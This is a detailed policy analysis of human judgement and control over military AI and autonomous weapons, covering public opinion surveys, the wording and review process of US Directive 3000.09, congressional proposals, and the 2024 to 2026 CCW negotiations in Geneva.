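Public opinion may limit how far governments can go in using military AI, and it depends heavily on what the machine does. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages for four of the countries show the pattern.

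| Use of AI | Germany | France | UK | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.19 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 | 5.10 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 | 5.14 |
| Identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 | 4.93 |
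| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 | 4.65 |

In all nine countries, people preferred the three non-lethal uses to the three lethal ones and liked the fully autonomous lethal system least. Average support for that system fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain. Differences between countries accounted for about 5% of the variation in overall support. Belief in the benefits of AI predicted support best, followed by a hawkish view of military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy barely predicted overall support, but it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous lethal system.

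The same people answered very differently when asked about principle. Germans averaged 6.17 out of 7, and Britons 6.13, in agreeing that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control. Yet Germans rated a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention at 4.15, slightly on the acceptable side. This may be because the survey described a defence system, which Jungherr and colleagues expect people to tolerate more than an offensive one. "Enemy units" may also have brought vehicles to mind, while "life and death" plainly refers to people. A government could quote either answer as evidence of what the public wants.

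The answers about target identification are similarly hard to interpret, because respondents were not told how long a person would look at each proposed target or what that person could check it against. Many respondents probably assumed that someone would examine the targets properly before an air strike.

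## The United States directive and the phrase "human judgment"

In the United States, the main rule on human involvement in weapons with autonomous functions is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires such weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but sets no minimum level.

A former official whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version of the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that the earlier version was widely misunderstood. Campaign groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside it believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited. According to Lawfare, the directive determines which weapons need an extra review before anyone develops them, but it neither bans nor approves any type of weapon.

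### Classes, reviews and tests

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by what an operator does:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator and steer itself to the one the operator picks.
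- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before entering service. Both approvals must come from the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They are joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, the officials verify that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not intended targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

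Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against "materiel" targets (equipment rather than people). Other autonomous weapons are exempt if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need".

Weapons exempt from senior review must still be tested. Testers must try every covered weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. If engineers later change the software, testers must check that the safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that changes caused by machine learning would also require new tests.

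For weapons under senior review, someone must also demonstrate that the displays, procedures and training allow people to exercise appropriate judgement. One way is to plant wrong targets, as in the drone experiments, and count how many the operators reject. The directive does not require this count, so a weapon could pass review without anyone knowing how often its operators catch a mistake.

It is hard to tell how strict the senior review is. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through it. Either the department had developed no weapon that needed the review, or it had classified its weapons in ways that avoided it. In 2023, an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since required notice of any waiver and annual reports, until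 the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence committees should be able to see from these reports how the department uses the review, but the public may not.

### Three weapons under the directive

| Weapon | Class | Senior review? | What a person judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at an aircraft the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No | Whether to attack this aircraft |
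| Ship's automatic gun, with an operator watching | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it defends the ship against incoming missiles | When to switch it to automatic, and whether to stop it |
| Munition that searches an area for enemy radars, with no recall | Autonomous | Yes, twice | Which area to search, when, and for what type of radar |

The missile may turn on its own radar late in its flight to search for the aircraft. The Department of Defense still calls it semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make the missile likely to find only the aircraft the pilot chose. The classification therefore depends on both how the missile works and how crews are meant to use it. The same missile would count as autonomous if pilots were meant to fire it into an area of sky to hit any aircraft of a certain model. The procedures can also fail. In Hawley's account of the second Patriot accident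 in 2003, the interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found an American jet.

The crew of a gun like Phalanx exercise most of their judgement before it fires, when they decide whether the threat is serious enough for automatic mode. An operator can stop the gun, but probably has too little time to assess each missile. The exemption from review by senior officials suits such a gun, but a weapon meant for materiel targets can still kill people. Patriot, which killed three allied and American airmen in 2003, would probably qualify for the exemption if the Army were developing it today. Without senior review, the ordinary tests would have to catch a fault like Patriot's overly broad missile profile.

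Under the 2023 glossary, an officer who loads a library of radar signals into the searching munition has not selected its targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a model of tank is not. By the same reasoning, a type of radar is not one either, so the munition selects the targets. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that a loitering munition is not autonomous in this sense if it only waits for the right moment to hit a target that a person has already designated. A munition that can also select targets itself needs the senior review.

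The officer's judgement therefore has to come before the launch, and it is adequate only if little is likely to change before the strike.

### The wording, taken apart

The full requirement is that weapons "will be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise" this judgement. This wording places the duty mainly on the people who build the weapon. A weapon with a clear display and a working abort button could meet the requirement even if nobody looks at the display during a particular attack. A separate rule tells the people who authorise or operate weapons to act "with appropriate care" and obey the law of war. Neither rule requires anyone to spend a given amount of time on a target or to check it against a second source.

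The directive refers to "commanders and operators", who are different people and may act at different times. A commander can exercise judgment by planning a mission the day before, and an operator by watching a screen during it. The directive does not specify how much of the judgment can come from planning.

"Appropriate" is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term" and explains that the right level can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who determines it. The second objection is only partly fair, because the three officials must verify that any weapon needing senior review allows an appropriate level. For exempt weapons, the armed service that develops them is mostly responsible.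 But neither the officials nor the services have a published standard for judging what is appropriate, and the word "levels" doesn't specify a minimum.

"Human" is the clearest word in the phrase. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and it describes autonomous weapons without saying that they judge or decide. In this respect its wording is better than the British and NATO definitions, which describe machines as understanding intent or making decisions.

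According to the Congressional Research Service, the phrase "human judgment" requires "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon. It does not require manual control of the weapon, although news reports often claim that it does. The directive's 2023 revision removed several references to control. Human Rights Watch reports that an official told campaigners the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment".

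Judgement and control are different. The officer with the searching munition may judge the situation very well but has no control after launch, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had control but almost no information to judge by. Final human authority needs both judgement, to know what is there and weigh whether to attack it, and control, to be able to refuse. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it takes the word to cover both the mental judgement and the physical act. But an operator who presses "accept" every ten seconds also controls the weapon in an ordinary sense, so changing the word would not by itself make anyone think harder.

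The Lieber Institute reads the directive more strictly, as requiring that people be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions when necessary. The text does not quite support this. It distinguishes supervised weapons from other autonomous ones by the operator's ability to intervene, which implies that operators of the others may lack that ability. The directive calls for clear procedures to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions, but does not require them to work after launch. One of the department's AI principles also calls for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but a munition that relies on an ordinary signal library may contain no AI.

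Finally, the judgement is "over the use of force", which could mean a whole mission or a single shot. The Congressional Research Service says it covers how, when, where and why a weapon is used, but doesn't mention whom or what it is used against. By definition, a semi-autonomous weapon needs an operator to select the target, but nobody has to know which target an autonomous weapon will hit.

The four questions set a very weak minimum, because somebody decides how, when, where and why to use almost any weapon, including a landmine. The design rules also require an autonomous weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask an operator before continuing. This prevents a weapon from carrying on long after the decision to use it. But although a weapon can easily detect that its two hours are up, it may have no way of detecting that children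 have arrived next to the radar.

### The case for a flexible standard

American officials have opposed a single fixed threshold for human input, including at the Geneva talks. The Lieber Institute suggests that a loitering munition in a complicated urban setting probably needs more human input than a system defending against drones under heavy attack. A rule strict enough for the munition could make the defensive system too slow to work. Hawley made the same point about Patriot.

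Remote control also depends on a radio link, and according to the War on the Rocks account, electronic warfare in Ukraine has disrupted remotely piloted systems. If the law required a person to approve every strike, jamming would make many of these weapons useless. The government also argues, in a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, that automated target identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

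These are good reasons to vary the required level of human involvement, but they do not show that no situation needs a minimum. A rule could set one level for shooting down missiles and a much higher one for attacking people in towns. The directive already makes a similar distinction by exempting certain defensive weapons from review. The accuracy argument also depends on tests of the particular weapon, and a weapon that is accurate against ships at sea may not be accurate in a city.

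The Lieber Institute paper is broadly sympathetic to the American position but shares some of this concern. It argues that the reported use of Lavender in Gaza shows how flexible judgement can "erode into nominal oversight" when a machine produces more targets than people can examine. It suggests minimum procedures for reviewing targets and stricter requirements for riskier functions. Either would set a minimum standard for what counts as "appropriate" without forcing an operator to approve every shot at an incoming missile.

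### What Human Rights Watch objects to

Human Rights Watch wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any that work without meaningful human control. The directive contains neither ban. It distinguishes between people and materiel mainly to relax the rules for weapons aimed at materiel. A weapon designed to target people could still go ahead if the senior officials approved it or if it received a waiver. The directive also applies only to the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

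The most serious of these faults is that the directive sets no stricter rule for weapons that target people. The case for flexibility relies heavily on missile defence, which a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not affect. The phrase "appropriate levels" does not oblige senior officials to ask for more judgement when the target is a person, though they might refuse a dangerous anti-personnel weapon anyway.

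The 2023 revision may also have made autonomous weapons easier to develop. Breaking Defense reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a working group to guide officials but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch thinks this clearer procedure could speed up development. It may be right, though speed alone is a weak objection. A clear review is also harder to skip by accident, and people who wrongly believed the old directive banned these weapons were not applying it properly.

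Human Rights Watch's objection to the new definition of "unintended engagements" is less convincing. The tests are supposed to reduce these engagements, which the 2012 directive defined as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target. The 2023 version changed this to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worries that the new wording leaves out indirect harm, such as damage to infrastructure that civilians depend on. But it quotes only the first part of the new definition. The rest adds collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so excessive indirect harm would still count.

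The definition is less clear about mistakes like the one in Minab. The officers who planned that strike apparently intended to hit the building but believed it belonged to a naval base. Whether the engagement was "unintended" depends on whether one describes the target as that building or as a school.

### Software that proposes targets

Another reason the directive has little bearing on Minab is that it applies only to weapons, and Maven, which reportedly recommended the school as a target, is targeting software. The missiles had to pass their tests, but the directive requires none for software that only lists targets for people to approve.

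*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes a broader definition. An autonomous weapon would be any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. This sensibly covers a program that assigns targets to a hundred drones, even if each drone only carries out commands. But the definition would not cover Maven in the Minab strike, because a person approved the targets.

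CSIS also describes this software as deciding "when and what to strike" and as the place where the lethal decision is made. That language is unnecessary in the CSIS definition because "select and engage" already identifies the software.

In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published on the website Just Security in July 2026, Tan (2026) argued for a more limited change. Tan thinks the department should update the definitions, because people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, but should not start again. The three examples support this view, since the 2023 glossary classifies each of them fairly clearly. To address targeting software, the department needs to change what the directive covers, and redefining "autonomous" would be an awkward way to do that.

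A House subcommittee proposed something closer to that in June 2026. The proposal covered AI for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That wording would cover Maven whether or not a person approved its output.

### An update ordered for September 2026

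On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December there was no public sign that the department had updated it, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. The law requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days.

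The memorandum gives mixed signals about what the update will contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that congressional Democrats fear weaker safety protocols and less human input. But the White House also wants military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The order to revise the directive uses a word related to "control", which the department removed from parts of the directive three years earlier. "Controllable" may not mean much for targeting, since people can monitor a system's overall performance without examining any individual attack.

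Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum puts accountability for AI in the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. This fits the directive, which relies on senior officials to decide what is appropriate.

### The Senate committee's "ultimate human responsibility"

Congress could write its own standard into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the annual defence bill. The rules largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft supports these weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

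The Senate text keeps the familiar phrase but would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the directive requires a weapon to allow that judgment. An unused abort button would therefore no longer be enough.

People must also be able to "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This is an odd expression, because people exercise judgement but bear responsibility. By itself it might add little, since a commander can be responsible for a killing that nobody thought about. The listed requirements are more useful. The weapons would have to:

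- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an engagement;
- have fail-safes that enable manual control;
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

On a plain reading, the searching munition that nobody can recall would fail the first three. A ship's automatic gun could pass all six, though its operator might still have too little time to intervene. The records would help an inquiry find out how a weapon came to hit a particular target, and a proposed repository of failures and near misses could reveal a recurring fault before it killed anyone. If the Army had kept and acted on such records, Hawley's warnings about Patriot might have been harder to ignore.

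The draft would also write the directive's senior review into law and set criteria for testing. It gives much of that work to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. With so little funding, the office might struggle to test how people and machines perform together, which takes longer and costs more than testing the machine alone.

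The text is stricter on nuclear weapons, prohibiting the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. It also leaves unclear whether using AI "for" a decision includes advising the person who makes it. If advice is not covered, a president with no other source to check could lawfully order a launch within minutes because a program had reported incoming missiles. The president would have made the decision, but in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

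On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the defence bill, based on its own June draft and the version the House passed in July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers had released versions that day and had not resolved all their differences. It is unclear from the committee's announcement whether the June rules on autonomous weapons are in the negotiated text, and they bind nobody unless they become law.

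## The Geneva talks and the wording of human control

The United States could choose the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" by itself, but in Geneva the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a phrase. The campaign group Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013. The states' expert group adopted its final report in September 2026, and the report refers to "control and human judgment" instead. The choice of wording matters most for what a commander must still be able to do after launching a weapon.

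States did most of the drafting from 2024 to 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes them as instructing the experts to agree on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on.

### What "meaningful" excludes

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a critique of British policy that asked the government to commit to such control over individual attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 briefing for the group. They thought most people would accept that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.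 If the phrase were only "human control", a government could point to that person and claim that the weapon was controlled.

Article 36 also listed what this control requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the weapon, its surroundings and the intended result. Someone must be able to judge and act in time, and someone must be accountable. These requirements are close to the four conditions of final human authority, but add one about the weapon itself.

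The list doesn't establish how much information or time is enough, so people who accept the phrase can still disagree about a fighter pilot who fires at a dot on a radar. Some supporters of the phrase care little about its exact words. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for a ban on weapons that inherently lack either meaningful human control or the "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in the chair's draft, and said the description mattered more than the term. Others care more about the wording. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists a side event at the September 2026 session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

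### Responsibility, anthropomorphism and the guiding principles

The expert group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, and the CCW's members endorsed the list that November. Under one principle, humans must remain responsible for decisions on using these weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), keeps this principle and adds that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The final report also keeps the principle, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

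The principle prevents an army from blaming its software, but the army can still blame an operator who had ten seconds and a cropped picture. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the principle but argued that responsibility can be meaningful only if control is meaningful too.

Another principle is that states should not anthropomorphise these technologies when they draft policy. The list does not name the state that proposed this or give a reason. Israel similarly objected to saying that weapons "decide". The principle is sensible, but a government can misuse it by arguing that, since machines never decide, a person must have decided, so no rule needs to require a human decision. The principle also does nothing to prevent a brief approval from being called a human decision.

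It is missing from the December 2025 draft. The ICRC did not include it among the elements it considered essential in August 2026, and in den Bosch did not mention it when he summarised the final report. The drafters still mostly followed it. Both the December and September texts describe the weapons as identifying, selecting and engaging targets, not as deciding or understanding.

### Which weapons the drafts cover

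The December draft describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this description if an operator set the parameters of the target. Under this wording, the officer who loaded the hypothetical radar-hunting munition's library of radar signals did not thereby select the radar it hit.

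An earlier draft also extended the description to weapons "that require only nominal human input after activation", as quoted in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). Under that wording, the hypothetical drone operator, who clears dozens of red boxes at ten seconds each, would have been using an autonomous weapon. Article 36 supported the wording as a way to close loopholes. The December 2025 draft does not contain it, so a government could argue that the drone falls outside the rules because the operator presses "accept".

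The final report may make that argument easier. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, the report excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target and the timing. On the last day, in den Bosch put his reading of this exclusion on record. According to the United Nations transcript, which was made by speech recognition, he said that people may also determine a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but that a class of targets is not enough if the weapon picks out the objects within it. The American directive similarly distinguishes between a formation and a model of tank. He added that the personnel must have "themselves determined" the group. A critic could use those words to argue that the drone operator determined nothing and only failed to object. That seems the better reading, but a government could dispute it.

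The final report also changed other parts of the description, which now covers weapons and components "operating together" that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". In den Bosch explained that the test is what a system can do, not what engineers designed it to do. A state could not exempt an air-defence system that can kill an aircrew merely because its main job is to shoot down missiles.

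Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that "operating together" is looser than the earlier wording. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the two are not functionally integrated, though they might still operate together. In a network, the sensor that finds a target and the program that checks it can change from one attack to the next, so Sari thinks equipment that is not itself a weapon might need a legal review. According to In den Bosch, both wordings mean the same thing. Sari's reading would have the advantage of covering targeting software that directs missiles from a separate computer, but it would be hard to apply if it covered every sensor that might someday contribute to an attack.

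### From a phrase to a list of measures

The December draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with the law. "Context-appropriate" means that the amount and timing of human involvement can vary. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked states directly whether people could exercise this judgement and control before a weapon selects its target. The phrase leaves that open, much as "appropriate levels" does in the United States, but the draft follows it with five measures that states "should" take:

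1. Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics.
2. Make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
3. Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
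4. Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself.
5. Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The radar-hunting munition could pass all five measures. Nobody can recall it, but the wording "and/or" means a self-destruct mechanism is enough, even one that works only when the fuel runs out. A machine that hunted people through a town would fail the fifth measure. That measure was no longer in the draft report by July 2026, according to ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

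States disagreed about whether the measures were duties or suggestions. In the September session, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel called them "practical tools" for particular circumstances and said that the United States and South Korea shared this understanding. Canada also did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh objected that expressions such as "can limit" risked "turning essential safeguards into options". The ICRC pointed out that the measures were already very general. They set no maximum area or time, for instance, and in places required only that a user be able to take a step, not that the user take it.

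The ICRC is right that little would remain of the list of limits if it became optional. If an army only had to consider limiting the area in which a weapon operates, it could consider a limit, reject it, and send the weapon across a whole country. The case for flexibility is stronger on how strict each limit should be than on whether there should be one.

A further problem, which Human Rights Watch raised in its January statement, is that the draft requires states to ensure human judgement and control but does not clearly ban weapons that make this impossible.

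### One clause in two versions

Under an earlier rolling text, states were to make the effects of these weapons "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Under the equivalent clause in the December draft, states need only ensure that the effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled" by the same people.

Suppose an army trains a weapon's image-recognition software to find enemy artillery. In realistic tests, 98 of every 100 objects the weapon attacks are guns. A commander sends it over a small area for one hour and expects it to destroy about ten guns, with a small chance of a mistake. It destroys nine guns and a combine harvester, killing the driver. Engineers study the recordings but cannot work out why the software mistook the harvester for a gun.

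Under the December clause, the commander has a good defence, because the tests gave a fair idea of the results and the limits on time and area controlled them. Under the earlier clause, the army would have to trace the error to its cause and explain it, which it cannot do. The December clause therefore permits a weapon whose individual strikes nobody can explain, as long as its overall results stay close to the forecast.

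The change has some advantages. The December clause requires people to control the effects, whereas the earlier one required only that the effects have certain qualities. Requiring explanations could also produce bad ones, since software can give a plausible account that has nothing to do with how it reached its output. But an inquiry into the driver's death would need to establish whether the cause was a poor photograph, a gap in the training data or somebody's choice of threshold, and it could not do so from a figure of 98%.

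Human Rights Watch asked for the deleted clause to be restored. The July draft report restored the four qualities in another paragraph, where the ICRC says they applied to the weapon's operation and functioning. In September, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep them. The text was then weakened in the last week of talks. Austria complained afterwards, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ICRC said a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had broad support but was not in the final text.

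### Where to put the word "human"

At the September session, the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel supported the new order because the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that people must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Britain also preferred it. Its diplomats argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs, and that the essential thing is for human judgement to apply the law.

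Pakistan objected that if "human" applied only to "judgment", readers might think a machine could control itself. Its delegate said that people set the area, the time limit and the target profile, and that there is "no other actor who would do these things". In a statement delivered on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch also asked for "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control".

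Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "control". An engineer can correctly say that a program controls a drone by turning it back at a boundary. A commander controls an attack by choosing the boundary and being able to call the drone back. Britain was right that both kinds of control are useful, but the treaty debate is about the second. If a report described the boundary program as "control", readers could easily assume that a person was supervising the drone when nobody was, even if the report never anthropomorphised the machine.

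Some of the wording puts "human" before "command" instead. The December draft's section on accountability refers to a "responsible chain of human command and control", although its list of measures has only a "chain of command and control". Stop Killer Robots replied in March 2026 that such chains "will and must always be human". According to the Japanese account, the final report calls for operation under responsible human command and control. "Human command" usefully identifies people who give orders and can answer for them, but it describes only how an army is organised. The chain of command behind the strike on the school in Minab was presumably human throughout, which doesn't tell us what anyone in it knew about the attack.

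### Whether control can end at launch

The chair's proposal also allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", based on the anticipated effects, that using the weapon will comply with the law. Norway took this to mean that a determination before activation is always enough. It accepted that this is sometimes enough, but argued that the duty of constant care, in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Pakistan worried that the determination could become "a substitute for the control rather than the reason for it".

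Israel thought the same words were too demanding because they might require a human determination for every use, which Israel argued IHL does not require. It proposed that people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that the use complies with IHL.

Norway, building on an Irish proposal, wanted people to make the necessary judgements and "retain the capacity to give effect" to them, including when changing circumstances require a new assessment. Singapore had already objected that the Irish wording seemed to demand constant control, which would be impossible for an air-defence weapon facing threats that arrive in seconds. Norway denied that the wording meant this, saying that a person must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon only when the law requires that judgement.

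These words matter in cases such as the radar-hunting munition, which an officer cannot recall after launch. The officer studies the area before launching it, but a school bus could break down beside one of the radars an hour later.

| Wording | Must a person assess the attack before launch? | Must a person be able to respond to the bus? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Yes, though only as something states "should" ensure | No, if the munition has a suitable self-destruct mechanism |
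| Chair's proposal, September 2026 | Yes | No, on Norway's reading |
| Norway's version | Yes | Yes, where the law requires a new assessment |
| Israel's version | No, as long as the use turns out to be lawful | No |

Norway's version would not ban the munition. Over empty sea, an officer can probably foresee everything that matters, so there may be nothing to reassess. In a district with roads and schools, the army would need a working radio link, a much shorter flight or a different weapon.

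Armies cannot recall artillery shells either, and nobody thinks every shell breaks the law. But a shell lands within a minute or two, whereas the munition circles for two hours. The longer the gap between launch and impact, the less an officer's original judgement applies to the people there when the warhead arrives.

The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said it does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC has the stronger argument, because nobody can limit an attack's effects on civilians without some way to influence those effects. Israel is right, though, that no rule of IHL names "human control" as a separate duty.

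According to In den Bosch's summary, the adopted text uses the chair's word order, "control and human judgment". The text also refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which resembles an American proposal for a neighbouring paragraph. Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that the phrase on control and judgment creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Other states had hoped the phrase would do more, and their consensus on the wording does not mean they agreed on what it requires.

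### What the Red Cross, campaigners and governments want

In its August working paper, the ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but wanted two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger. The ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

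The second was a rule allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. For the same reason, an autonomous weapon could not attack the lorry in the attack described at the start of this account, although a crew that kept checking it still could. Software would need less capability to follow this rule than one requiring it to notice when soldiers have got out.

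Human Rights Watch also wants references to human rights law and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but it was willing to leave both for later negotiations. After the final session, Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was enough to begin negotiating.

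Russia told the September preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control an important element in complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. A country could therefore endorse human control while accepting almost any arrangement, including nominal human approval.

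The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding document would be best because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It repeated its argument that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is good, because a treaty written around today's sensors could become outdated. But it is a weaker objection to the ICRC's proposed ban, which depends on whether a person triggers the weapon and not on how the sensor works.

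The states seeking a treaty think existing law does not cover enough. They want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability, in den Bosch told Reuters in March, in a report carried by ThePrint. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70. A group of seven (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed finishing a draft treaty in 2027. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

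### The agreement of 21 November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what the experts should do next, but they could not even adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes one of the three available proposals, from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer. The figures for the other two come from 日本時事新聞.

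| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Group of seven | A new protocol to the CCW | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol to the CCW | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument whose legal nature is open | 2028 | 10 a year |

The talks ran past their scheduled end and concluded early on Saturday 21 November. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that states had settled on "elaborate" instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The experts will still have to bargain over every sentence, so their daily work may look much like a negotiation, but no state has promised that the result will be a treaty.

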